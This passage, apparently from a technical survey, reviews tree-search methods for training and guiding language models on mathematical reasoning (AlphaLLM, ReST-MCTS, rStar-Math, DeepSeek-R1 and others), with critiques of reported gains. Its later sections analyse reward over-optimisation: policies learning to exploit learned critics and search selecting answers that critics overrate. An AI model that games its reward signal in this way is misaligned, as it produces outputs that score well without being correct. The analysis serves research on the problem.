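| Preferences between complete answers | A–A1 over each of the three wrong answers |
| Preferences between sibling steps | A over B, and A1 over A2 |
| Training a critic | 0.25 at the root, 0.5 after A, 0 after B, 1 after A1, 0 after A2, B1 and B2 |
| Reinforcement learning with credit for steps | A and A1 become more probable; A2, B, B1 and B2 become less probable |

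B1 and B2 yield no pair because both are wrong.

### Imitating good answers and retraining the critics

AlphaLLM uses imitation, which is ordinary fine-tuning. This adjusts the policy π to reduce −log π(y | x) for each chosen answer y to a problem x. In the example, A and A1 become more probable. The policy gets no example of the mistake in A2, although the search found it.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, built an early loop that retrains the policy and its critics, a value function and an ORM. Like a Go program choosing moves, their system, TS-LLM, searches from the current step, draws the next step with a probability that rises with its visit count, and never undoes a step it has chosen. As in AlphaMath, the policy learns only from solutions with the right result, while the critics learn from wrong ones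 too.

Feng and colleagues ran one round on GSM8K with LLaMA2-7B, which they had already fine-tuned on the training problems. Under greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. They also combined the old and new policies with the old and new critics, so their results show what each contributes when the model searches:

| Accuracy with search | Old critics | New critics |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 51.9 | 53.2 |
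| New policy | 54.1 | 56.5 |

The new policy alone adds 2.2 points, the new critics alone add 1.3, and together they add 4.6. The combined gain is 1.1 points more than the sum of the separate gains, which is within the statistical error for 1,319 test problems.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, ran a similar loop for two rounds, with a critic that estimates progress as well as correctness. The value starts at 0, and each step changes it by

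± (1 − value so far) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of steps still needed to reach the right answer. The sign is plus if the tree contains a route from the step to the right answer, and minus otherwise. After a wrong step, m stays as it was, and the value never falls below 0. In the jacket problem, A leaves one step to go, so the value rises by 1/2. A1 finishes the solution and adds the other 1/2. A2 subtracts 0.5/2 and leaves 0.25, and B stays at 0.

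With this formula, the value of a correct solution rises in equal steps from 0 to 1, and rises faster if the solution is shorter. However, a finished solution with a wrong answer can keep most of the credit for the steps before the mistake. If a ten-step solution goes wrong only in its last step, its value is 0.9 − 0.1/2 = 0.85. This still ranks it below a correct solution, but it is a poor estimate of its chance of success, which is zero.

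In each round, the policy trained on solutions that reached the known answer, and the critic trained on steps on or beside those solutions. Most of the training problems were mathematical. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues report the following accuracy on MATH without search:

| Starting model | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on MetaMath's data | 29.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 |
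| SciGLM-6B, a science model | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.9 |

They conclude that all three models improve continuously, which is true of the average over MATH and two collections of science and exam questions. On MATH itself, two of the three ended up worse than they started. Llama's gain is also smaller than it looks, because the untrained model already scores 30.0% when its prompt includes a few worked examples. Much of the first round of training may have taught it to answer without those examples.

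### Learning which step to prefer

Preference learning also uses the mistakes in a tree. It usually relies on DPO, the method that STAIR applies to safety. For a preferred text w and a rejected text l, DPO compares how much training has changed the probability of each:

h = log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − log [π(l) / π₀(l)]

Here π₀ is a fixed reference policy, normally the model before this training. Training then reduces

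−log [1 / (1 + e^(−βh))]

where the constant β controls how closely the policy stays to π₀. At the start h is 0. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, h rises to 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and the loss falls. Only the difference counts, so training can also reduce the loss by making both steps less probable, as long as B loses more.

Sibling steps make good pairs for DPO because everything before them is the same, so the only difference is the step that decided the result. Independently sampled answers usually differ from the first line on, so comparing them changes the probability of every step in both, whether or not that step mattered.

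Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, take one pair from each level of the tree, consisting of the siblings with the highest and lowest values. Because these values are noisy, they treat each label as wrong with probability

α = N(l) / (N(w) + N(l))

where N counts visits. If the search visited the preferred step nine times and the rejected step three times, α is 0.25. Training then gives a weight of 0.75 to the pair as labelled and 0.25 to the reversed pair. With equal visit counts, the two halves cancel and the pair expresses no preference.

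Values in these trees combine a score for the final answer, +1 if right and −1 if wrong, with the model's own estimate of the probability that a partial answer is correct. This self-evaluation depends partly on the known solution, because its prompt includes an example answer based on that solution. Xie and colleagues measured how often the model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. On MATH, it did so 76.6% of the time with the example answer and 48.1% without it.

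The starting model was a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and programming problems. Preference learning raised its accuracy when answering without search from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH. The higher figures in the abstract, 81.8% and 34.7%, come from a version that also adds written reference solutions to the search trees. These solutions raised the share of correct training labels from 81.2% to 97.9%.

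Xie and colleagues also tested whether each round needs new trees. On mathematics, training only on trees from the original policy worked nearly as well as building new ones with the updated policy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored only 70.8%, compared with 76.4% with new trees. One possible reason, according to their theoretical analysis, is that a policy may start to make mistakes during training that the original policy practically never made, so the old trees contain no examples of them. Training was unstable even with new trees, and validation accuracy repeatedly rose to a peak and then fell.

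*Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* describes AlphaLLM-CPL, the successor to AlphaLLM, which builds its search trees once and focuses on the order of the training examples. It selects pairs of siblings and pairs of complete answers whose values differ by at least a set margin. Before each pass over the data, it ranks the pairs by the difference in reward between the two members plus the difference in their probabilities under the current policy. Training starts with the pairs that are already easiest to tell apart, and takes one pair from every problem before taking a second from any.

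After this training, LLaMA2-7B rose from 14.6% to 36.5% on GSM8K and Mistral-7B from 38.5% to 57.3%. On a subset of MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 28.2% to 33.1%. These gains include the effect of an initial stage in which the models learned to imitate the best answers. The researchers also tested the model every 200 training steps and reported the best result, which inflates the score if they used the test problems to choose it. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K's written solutions brought LLaMA2-7B higher, to 41.4%.

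Preference learning runs short of examples when a model becomes too good at its training problems. Singh, Chakraborty and Nambi (2025), in *Self-Evolved Preference Optimization for Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Small Language Models*, kept only the steps that a PRM rated best and worst at each level. In 68% of cases, both resulting answers were right. To get wrong answers to these problems, they had a 3-billion-parameter model solve them instead of the original 7-billion-parameter one. This restores the contrast between right and wrong answers, but it trains the policy to avoid another model's mistakes, which are less useful than its own if Xie and colleagues' analysis is right.

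### rStar-Math

rStar-Math, from Microsoft Research Asia, combines imitation, preferences and a critic that improves along with the policy. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, collected 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers, mostly from public sources. They had GPT-4 write some of the problems and kept those for which at least three of its ten solutions agreed.

Each step in rStar-Math consists of a line of explanation and the Python code that carries it out. The system runs this code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the step if the program fails. Guan and colleagues call the resulting solutions "step-by-step verified", but this test only shows that the code runs. Step B above would pass even though it wrongly adds discounts of 25% and 10% to get 35%, because the addition is valid Python.

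The known answers provide the stronger check. Each solution that passes through a step adds 1 to the step's score if its final answer is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. The policy learns to imitate the two correct solutions to each problem with the highest average scores. Guan and colleagues consider the scores too imprecise to distinguish a good step from a slightly better one, so when training the critic, they use them only to pick two good and two bad steps that follow the same partial answer. They then train the critic with the Bradley–Terry model to rate the good steps higher.

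The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, went through four rounds. In round 1, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, built the search trees. From round 2 on, the 7-billion-parameter policy built its own, with 16 attempts per problem, and from round 3 the new critic guided the search. In round 4, the system made up to 128 attempts at problems it had not yet solved. Over the four rounds, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%, and among olympiad-level problems from 21% to 81%. Guan and colleagues then checked 20 of the unsolved problems by hand, found that 19 were labeled with wrong answers, and ran no further rounds.

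| Accuracy on MATH | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training | 58.8 | – |
| After round 1 | 69.6 | 75.2 |
| After round 2 | 73.6 | 86.6 |
| After round 3 | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| After round 4 | 78.4 | 89.4 |

The paper's main result, a rise from 58.8% to 90.0%, compares a single answer from the untrained model with the best of 64 search trajectories from the trained one. When the model answers without search, training accounts for 19.6 points of this gain. More than half of that (10.8 points) came in round 1 from the large model's solutions, so the claim that rStar-Math works without distillation from superior models is hard to accept. Still, the small model overtook its teacher, the large model, which scores 75.3% on MATH and 13.3% on AIME 2024. After round 4, the small model scored 26.7% on AIME without search.

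After round 1, the improvement with search comes mostly from the critic. When Guan and colleagues kept the round 1 policy but used later critics, accuracy with search rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Using the final policy as well raised it to 89.4%. Without search, the trained policy also does worse on MATH than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen's own trained version of the same model, which scores 82.6%. It does better on olympiad problems, with 47.1% against 41.6%.

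The main loops differ in their design and in how much of the gain remains without search:

| System | Model | Reward | Rounds | Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-LLM | LLaMA2-7B | Known answers; value function and ORM retrained | 1 | GSM8K | 41.4 → 47.9 | 51.9 → 56.5 |
| ReST-MCTS | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Known answers; critic of progress retrained | 2 | MATH | 20.8 → 34.3 | – |
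| AlphaLLM-CPL | LLaMA2-7B | Fixed critics | 1 set of trees | GSM8K | 14.6 → 36.5 | – |
| rStar-Math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Known answers; code that runs; critic of preferences retrained | 4 | MATH | 58.8 → 78.4 | 75.2 (round 1) → 89.4 |

### Credit for single steps in reinforcement learning

These loops collect a large set of solutions, train on it and start again. Reinforcement learning updates the policy continually, using answers it has only just written. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the best-known example for language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses neither a search tree nor a critic. For each question, the policy writes 16 complete answers, and a program gives each one a reward r. The credit for an answer is

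(r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer if the answer's credit is positive and lowers it if the credit is negative. Other terms in the training objective limit the size of each change and keep the policy close to a reference model.

Suppose the policy had sampled the four answers to the jacket problem independently. Their rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so GRPO gives the right answer a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The correct step A occurs in the right answer and in one wrong answer, so it receives both credits and becomes more probable on balance. Step B becomes less probable both times it occurs. GRPO therefore tends to reward correct steps if the policy samples enough answers, but a correct step loses probability whenever a later mistake makes the answer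 wrong.

A tree can reduce this noise because it contains several continuations of the same step. *DeepSearch* (2025) places tree search inside reinforcement learning and gives each step its own credit:

(q(s) − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here q(s) is the value of the text up to and including the step, and the standard deviation is computed over all finished answers in the tree. If q is the average reward of the answers below a step, A gets (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +0.58 even in the answer that later goes wrong. The mistaken step, A2, gets −0.58, so it is the only step in that answer that loses probability.

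DeepSearch also chooses where to search next by comparing unfinished nodes across the whole tree and expanding the most promising one, rather than walking down from the root each time. It also selects which wrong answers to learn from. The most useful were those the policy had written with the greatest confidence, and training on them gave an average score 0.86 points higher than training on wrong answers picked at random. The experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that already had extensive training in reasoning, so they don't show how much a larger model would gain.

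### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

DeepSeek tried both tree search and process reward models before it settled on GRPO, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists them under "unsuccessful attempts". The tree search followed AlphaZero's approach. The language model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model guided the search. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found.

DeepSeek attributes the failure to two differences from board games. First, text branches far more, so the team limited the number of children per node, which could leave the search stuck among mediocre options. Second, the value model was hard to train, and because it guides every step of the search, its weakness made it hard for the language model to keep improving. AlphaGo relied on a value estimate that kept getting better, which DeepSeek could not reproduce with text.

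When Feng and colleagues raised the maximum number of children per node from 6 to 50 on a number puzzle called Game24, the accuracy of their search rose from 41.6% to 74.5%. This supports the point that a limit set too low can remove the right step before any critic scores it.

DeepSeek rejected PRMs for related reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to label well. The team also found that a policy learns to exploit a learned critic during long training, and that retraining the critic takes more resources and complicates training. For reasoning tasks, it therefore based rewards only on fixed rules, such as comparing the final result with a known answer or running a program on test cases. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

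Training with these rewards started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and raised the accuracy of single answers on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. It ran for 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

This seems to contradict rStar-Math's success, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for the failed attempts and states that they do not prove the methods unworkable. Several differences could explain the contrast. rStar-Math breaks its solutions into short pieces of code, so it has a workable definition of a step, whereas DeepSeek wanted a method for reasoning in general. rStar-Math also started with solutions from a much larger model and made extra attempts at hard problems until most of them had a correct solution.

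Its critic learns from comparisons, so it does not need the precise values that DeepSeek had trouble with. This seems to matter less than one might expect. When Guan and colleagues trained a critic on the numerical scores instead, accuracy with search on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 89.4% for the critic trained on preferences, a difference of six problems out of 500.

The size of the model probably matters more. In DeepSeek's first experiments with GRPO, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME. The team later had more success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. rStar-Math's policy, from the next generation of the same family, reached 26.7% without search. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this difference is little more than one problem. For small mathematical models,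 the two approaches appear about equally good. The large advantage of reinforcement learning on final answers appeared with a model almost a hundred times larger, and nobody has published a comparable run of rStar-Math at that size.

DeepSeek has since fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. Without tree search, the fine-tuned model scored 92.8% on MATH and 55.5% on AIME 2024. rStar-Math's best results with search, using a model of the same size and 64 trajectories per problem, are 90.0% and 53.3%.

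Comparisons "without search" have become less clear, however, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 do some searching within a single answer. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and switched approaches, so an early mistake no longer has to spoil the whole answer. The policy itself decides when to go back, so there is no separate critic whose errors could mislead it, and the reward for the final result also trains this decision. But the model follows one line of reasoning at a time and sometimes continues with a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems in one attempt and 90.0% in at least one of 64 attempts, so the report still describes a role for voting or tree search on top of long reasoning.

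### Trees compared with plain sampling

DeepSeek's result compares two whole systems and leaves open whether trees provide better training data than simpler methods. The natural alternative is to sample many complete answers, keep the good ones and train on those. Several of the studies above tested this with the same starting model. All the scores are for the trained policy without search, and "step-level DPO" is the method of Xie and colleagues without written reference solutions:

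| System | Model | Test | Before | Trained on sampled answers | Trained on trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-LLM | LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 41.4 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| ReST-MCTS | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 20.8 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| ReST-MCTS | Mistral-7B | MATH | 29.3 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| ReST-MCTS | SciGLM-6B | MATH | 25.2 | 25.9 | 23.9 |
| Step-level DPO | Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 75.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Step-level DPO | Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.9 | 32.9 | 32.2 |
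| Step-level DPO | Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.6 | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| Step-level DPO | Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 54.1 | 63.1 | 74.8 |
| rStar-Math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 58.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

Training on trees beats training on samples in seven of the nine comparisons, but usually by a point or less. TS-LLM's advantage is about five problems out of 1,319. The two methods mostly helped or harmed the same models, and to a similar extent. This suggests that most of the effect comes from selecting good answers, however the model found them.

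Xie and colleagues provide the fairest of these tests, because they gave both methods a comparable amount of computation. Tree search did slightly better on GSM8K and slightly worse on MATH. Its large advantage on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, is the strongest evidence for it. But a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, scored 79.3% there, higher than either method. Xie and colleagues note that longer reasoning can introduce errors on such questions. In one of their examples, the model correctly reasons that deforestation releases carbon into the air, but further reasoning leads it to the wrong conclusion that oxygen will increase.

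rStar-Math's advantage of 5 points on MATH would be important if it came from the trees alone. The trend is consistent, since data from trees gave equal or better results on all seven tests that Guan and colleagues used. For the comparison, they sampled 32 answers per problem and ranked them with an ORM, whereas the tree search made up to 128 attempts at hard problems and used a critic at every step. They do not report that the two methods used equal computation. The trees may therefore owe part of their advantage to a larger budget, which would have brought more hard problems into the training data.

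In theory, tree search should help most on problems that the model rarely solves. Suppose a solution needs three difficult steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. Independent sampling then needs an average of a thousand complete attempts to find one right solution. A search whose critic always recognises the right step needs only about ten tries per step, or thirty in total. This advantage disappears if the critic cannot tell right steps from wrong ones. Search also adds little on easy problems, because a handful of samples already includes a right answer. Most of the problems in these experiments were fairly easy for their models or had critics of doubtful quality, so one would expect small differences.

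Feng and colleagues also compared their tree method with reinforcement learning by training GPT-2-small, a model with 125 million parameters, to write answers that score well with a critic of human preferences. The average score without search was 0.39 before training, 1.16 after training on filtered samples, 1.87 after training on answers from tree search, and 2.53 after training with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Reinforcement learning can therefore gain more than a single round of imitating tree search, even with a learned reward. The comparison doesn't show which method is more efficient, because PPO made many updates while the tree method had only one round.

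### Tree search in the training of current models

Most published research has followed DeepSeek's approach. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed reinforcement learning for language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found that PPO and GRPO dominate. Most current work uses methods without a critic, such as GRPO, and nearly all of it assigns credit based on complete answers. They treat tree search as one of several ways to make a model explore, along with simpler ones such as sampling more randomly. They see learned value estimates as a neglected opportunity, especially for long tasks, where the reward arrives many steps after the decisions that earned it.

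Tree search is still used in more specialised work. AlphaProof, for example, uses it throughout training. Wei and colleagues list loops that use tree search to generate training data for medicine, chemistry and models that process images as well as text.

It is not publicly known whether the strongest models of 2026 learned from search trees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish few details of how they train their models, and high scores do not prove that a model learned from tree search, since DeepSeek-R1 achieved high scores without it. A company could also use tree search in only one stage of training, for example to find solutions to problems that ordinary sampling never solves, and use reinforcement learning for everything else.

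## Why search magnifies a critic's errors

Most of the tree searches described so far rely on a critic's scores, which contain errors. Even when neither the model nor the critic is being trained, a larger search often finds answers that score higher without being better, and sometimes they are worse. *Over-optimisation* means selecting so hard for a proxy score, such as a critic's, that true quality stops improving or gets worse.

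### The candidate with the luckiest error

Suppose a search has to choose between two partial answers, only one of which is a viable prefix, meaning that the model can still reach the right result from it. The viable prefix should score 2 points higher, but the critic's scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The non-viable answer then gets the higher score 8% of the time. With 15 non-viable answers, at least one outscores the viable prefix about 40% of the time, and with 63, this rises to 62%. The critic is equally accurate in all three cases, but more candidates mean more chances for a large error, and choosing the highest score favours the candidates the critic overrates most.

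In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth.

A wider search also finds more viable candidates, which can outweigh this effect. Suppose one candidate in sixteen is viable. A search with 16 candidates then has one viable candidate and 15 rivals, and it picks a rival 40% of the time. With 64 candidates, there are four viable ones and 60 rivals, and the search picks a rival 20% of the time. With errors of this kind, widening the search does harm only if nearly all the extra candidates are bad, which may happen on problems the model can hardly solve.

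The same reasoning applies to finished answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that is the sum of true quality X and an independent error Z. If both are normally distributed with mean 0, an answer with score s has an expected true quality of

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true quality and the critic's error have equal variance, then on average half of a high score comes from error. With both variances set to 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.5 and an average true quality of 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. A larger search increases the critic's overestimate but also finds better answers, so errors like these make the gain smaller than the scores suggest without making the search harmful.

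Quality falls only if the critic's worst errors are concentrated among its highest scores. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a certain false argument, and the critic always gives it the top score. Best-of-10 returns such an answer 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Testing the critic on ordinary answers would barely reveal the flaw, because it affects only 0.1% of them.

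### The rise and fall of best-of-N

Gao and colleagues measured an actual fall in quality. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its choices between pairs of answers served as training data for smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smaller critics then picked the best of n answers, and the large model scored their picks. By this measure, quality first rose with n and then fell, following the formula

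gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The constants α and β depend on the critic. d measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers from the policy's own, and its square is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As n increases, d grows slowly, from 1.4 for n = 16 to 2.4 for n = 1,000 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at 60,000.

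According to this formula, quality falls slowly when best-of-N over-optimises. If quality peaks at n = 1,000, raising n to 60,000 loses only 9% of the gain. A tree search can select much harder because it selects at every step. A greedy search that keeps the best of 16 candidates at each of 20 steps can reach d = 6 with only 320 sampled steps, whereas best-of-N would need more than 10¹⁶ complete answers to reach the same d. This comparison is rough, because Gao and colleagues found that different methods can have very different effects at the same d.

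In these experiments, quality peaked at a higher level when the critic was larger or had more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much additional data can help. If a critic learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, they prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{d², ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof rests on a simple observation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the critic knows nothing about the others, and the best of 2M random draws is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Once d² exceeds the logarithmic term, harder selection cannot raise the limit. Doubling the limit by collecting data takes roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons.

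Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and critics with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and let each critic choose among up to 8,192 answers. Each critic's highest gain across all n grew almost exactly in line with √(ln M), though ln M fits nearly as well for the smallest critic. The close fit is somewhat surprising, because the theory assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, while a real critic learns features that many answers share.

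Khalaf and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, as n grows, the expected true quality of the selected answer follows one of four patterns: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They call reward hacking inevitable in the theorem's title, but the theorem allows other outcomes.

The theorem as printed is too general because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers are good if the critic's score puts them between the 50th and the 90th percentile or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-3 then returns a good answer 61% of the time, best-of-50 only 5% and best-of-1,000 63%, so quality changes direction twice as the number of samples grows. The result holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the critic's score increases. This is plausible for a critic that is reliable up to some score and misleading above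 it.

### Risks that add up over steps

Best-of-N selects once, at the end, while tree search selects at every step. If each step has a 5% chance of losing the last viable prefix, a 20-step search ends with a viable prefix only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Joo and Klabjan turn this argument into theorems in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They assume that the critic's score is the true value plus a bias of limited size and an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The search is greedy, so it keeps only the prefix with the highest score. Suppose a step has V viable and W non-viable candidates, and let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one, with bias included. Then for any number λ,

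P(the search picks a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^V · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^W]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first factor is the probability that every viable candidate has an error below λ. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate has an error above Γ + λ. If both happen, a non-viable candidate must win. For one viable prefix with fifteen rivals, σ = 1 and Γ = 2, the best choice of λ gives a risk of at least 20%. The exact risk is 40%, so the bound is loose, but it correctly shows that the risk grows with the size of the errors relative to Γ and with the number of non-viable candidates.

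A second theorem also accounts for the model that proposes the candidates. If each of N candidates is viable with probability p, the probability that none is viable is (1 − p)^N. This is 36% for N = 16 and p = 1/16, and no critic can help when there are no viable candidates. A corollary multiplies the probabilities of survival over all the steps, as in the calculation with the 5% risk.

Keeping several prefixes at each step reduces the risk. If the search keeps the four highest-scoring prefixes, it loses the only viable one out of sixteen 11% of the time instead of 40%, because at least four of the other fifteen must outscore it.

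According to the abstract, bad prefixes become more likely to receive spuriously high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. The theorems instead show that the accumulated risk grows with depth even if the critic's errors do not. Joo and Klabjan also treat the loss of the last viable prefix as final, but a model can sometimes recover by correcting its mistakes, so the calculation is too pessimistic for models that routinely check and revise their work.

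### How accurate a critic has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a critic must be for tree search to be useful. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries for two collections, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for problems from GSM8K. A simulated critic scored each program by comparing its result with the correct one, but inverted a fixed share of the scores. When the critic was at most 80% accurate, tree search did worse than re-ranking, which is best-of-N with a handful of complete programs. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform re-ranking.

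This search needs such an accurate critic partly because of how it scores steps. Each step receives the highest score among its rollouts, so one mistaken approval is enough to give a wrong step a high score. Suppose a wrong step has five rollouts, all wrong. A critic that is 80% accurate approves at least one of them 67% of the time. At 90% accuracy this falls to 41%, and at 99% to 5%.

Chen and colleagues also tried real language models as critics:

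| Critic | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, tree search | Bird, re-ranking | Bird, tree search | GSM8K, re-ranking | GSM8K, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5 | 55.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3 | 56.2 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown each program's output | 67.0 | 66.0 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 47.6 | 51.0 |
| Perfect critic (simulated) | 71.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 29.3 | 64.1 | 73.0 |

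With real critics, tree search never beats re-ranking by a statistically significant margin, although it takes at least 10 to 20 times as long. Its lead on GSM8K is especially uncertain because tree search was run on only 100 of the 500 problems. Showing the critic what each program returned raised accuracy on Spider by about 10 points for tree search and 9 for re-ranking, far more than any change of search method did.

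The critic's errors explain only some of tree search's failures. Chen and colleagues examined 61 problems that, with their strongest critics, re-ranking solved and tree search did not. In 35 of them, the critic ranked a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search stopped before it found a correct program.

These critics are from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones are considerably more accurate on mathematics. But the accuracy a search needs also depends on how many scores it compares and how it combines them, so 90% is not a universal threshold.

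### What happens as the search grows

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, kept their critics fixed and varied the size of the search. They compared beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring prefixes at each step, with independent sampling of the same number of complete answers. Their measure was coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer. The following table shows the lead of beam search over sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath-7B with a value model as the critic:

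| Complete answers | MATH level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, trained only on levels 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

The critic's guidance helps at every level with a single answer, but with 32 answers, guided search falls behind everywhere. The gap is widest where guidance should be most useful, on hard problems and on problems unlike those in the training data.

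To find the cause, Yu and colleagues used rollouts to check which prefixes were viable. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had written viable prefixes at every selection step until the critic discarded them all. The critic did this most often where viable prefixes were rare. Generating more candidates at the first step did little to help the critic keep a viable one, and sometimes made it less likely to do so.

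Coverage favors independent sampling over beam search. Answers from a beam search often share their first steps, so 32 of them vary less than 32 independent answers. The extra variety helps if a checker can identify the right answer, as in formal proof. Otherwise a critic has to choose one, and some of the advantage is lost.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared methods by the accuracy of the one answer they finally return. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with Qwen's own 7-billion-parameter PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

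| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 answers | 71.4 |
| Best-of-8, by the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes (best variant) | 71.9 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 |
| At least one right answer among 8 | 79.8 |

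Best-of-8 comes first, although its leads over beam search and Monte Carlo tree search are not statistically significant. Both kinds of tree search generate many more tokens without doing better. More than tripling the number of candidates per step did not help greedy search either. The last row shows that the model produces at least one right answer in eight attempts on 79.8% of the problems, so the PRM's choices lose about 7 points compared with perfect selection.

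Best-first search returns to the highest-scoring unfinished prefix anywhere in the tree and stops at the first finished answer. It relies most on comparing scores of prefixes of different lengths, and it does worst by far.

The PRM's scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and at 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM becomes less reliable further from the end. Some decline is unavoidable, because the outcome is still open early in a solution and even a perfect value estimate would correlate with it less strongly. Either way, the search has to discard prefixes when the scores contain the least information about the outcome. The correlation was also lower on problem sets other than GSM8K and MATH, on which the PRM had trained.

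These results differ from AlphaLLM's on MATH, where tree search clearly beat re-ranking. However, AlphaLLM's critics were trained on its own policy's attempts at problems from the same collection. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model and one PRM, so their comparison shows only that tree search is not always worthwhile with a good modern critic.

### Why averaging rollouts is safer

A single lucky score affects Monte Carlo tree search less because the search averages the results of simulations that pass through a node. Averaging n independent scores reduces the standard deviation of the error from σ to σ/√n. In the example with fifteen rivals, if the search gives every candidate four independent scores and compares the averages, the risk of picking a rival falls from 40% to 2.5%.

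Selection also protects against overrated steps, because such a step attracts more visits and their results pull its average down. Greedy search and beam search never return to a prefix they have dropped, so they cannot correct an unlucky score. The search that Cinquin and colleagues used also averages only the PRM's scores for finished answers, which are its most reliable. They suggest this is why it had the best average rank among their tree searches, despite its middling accuracy.

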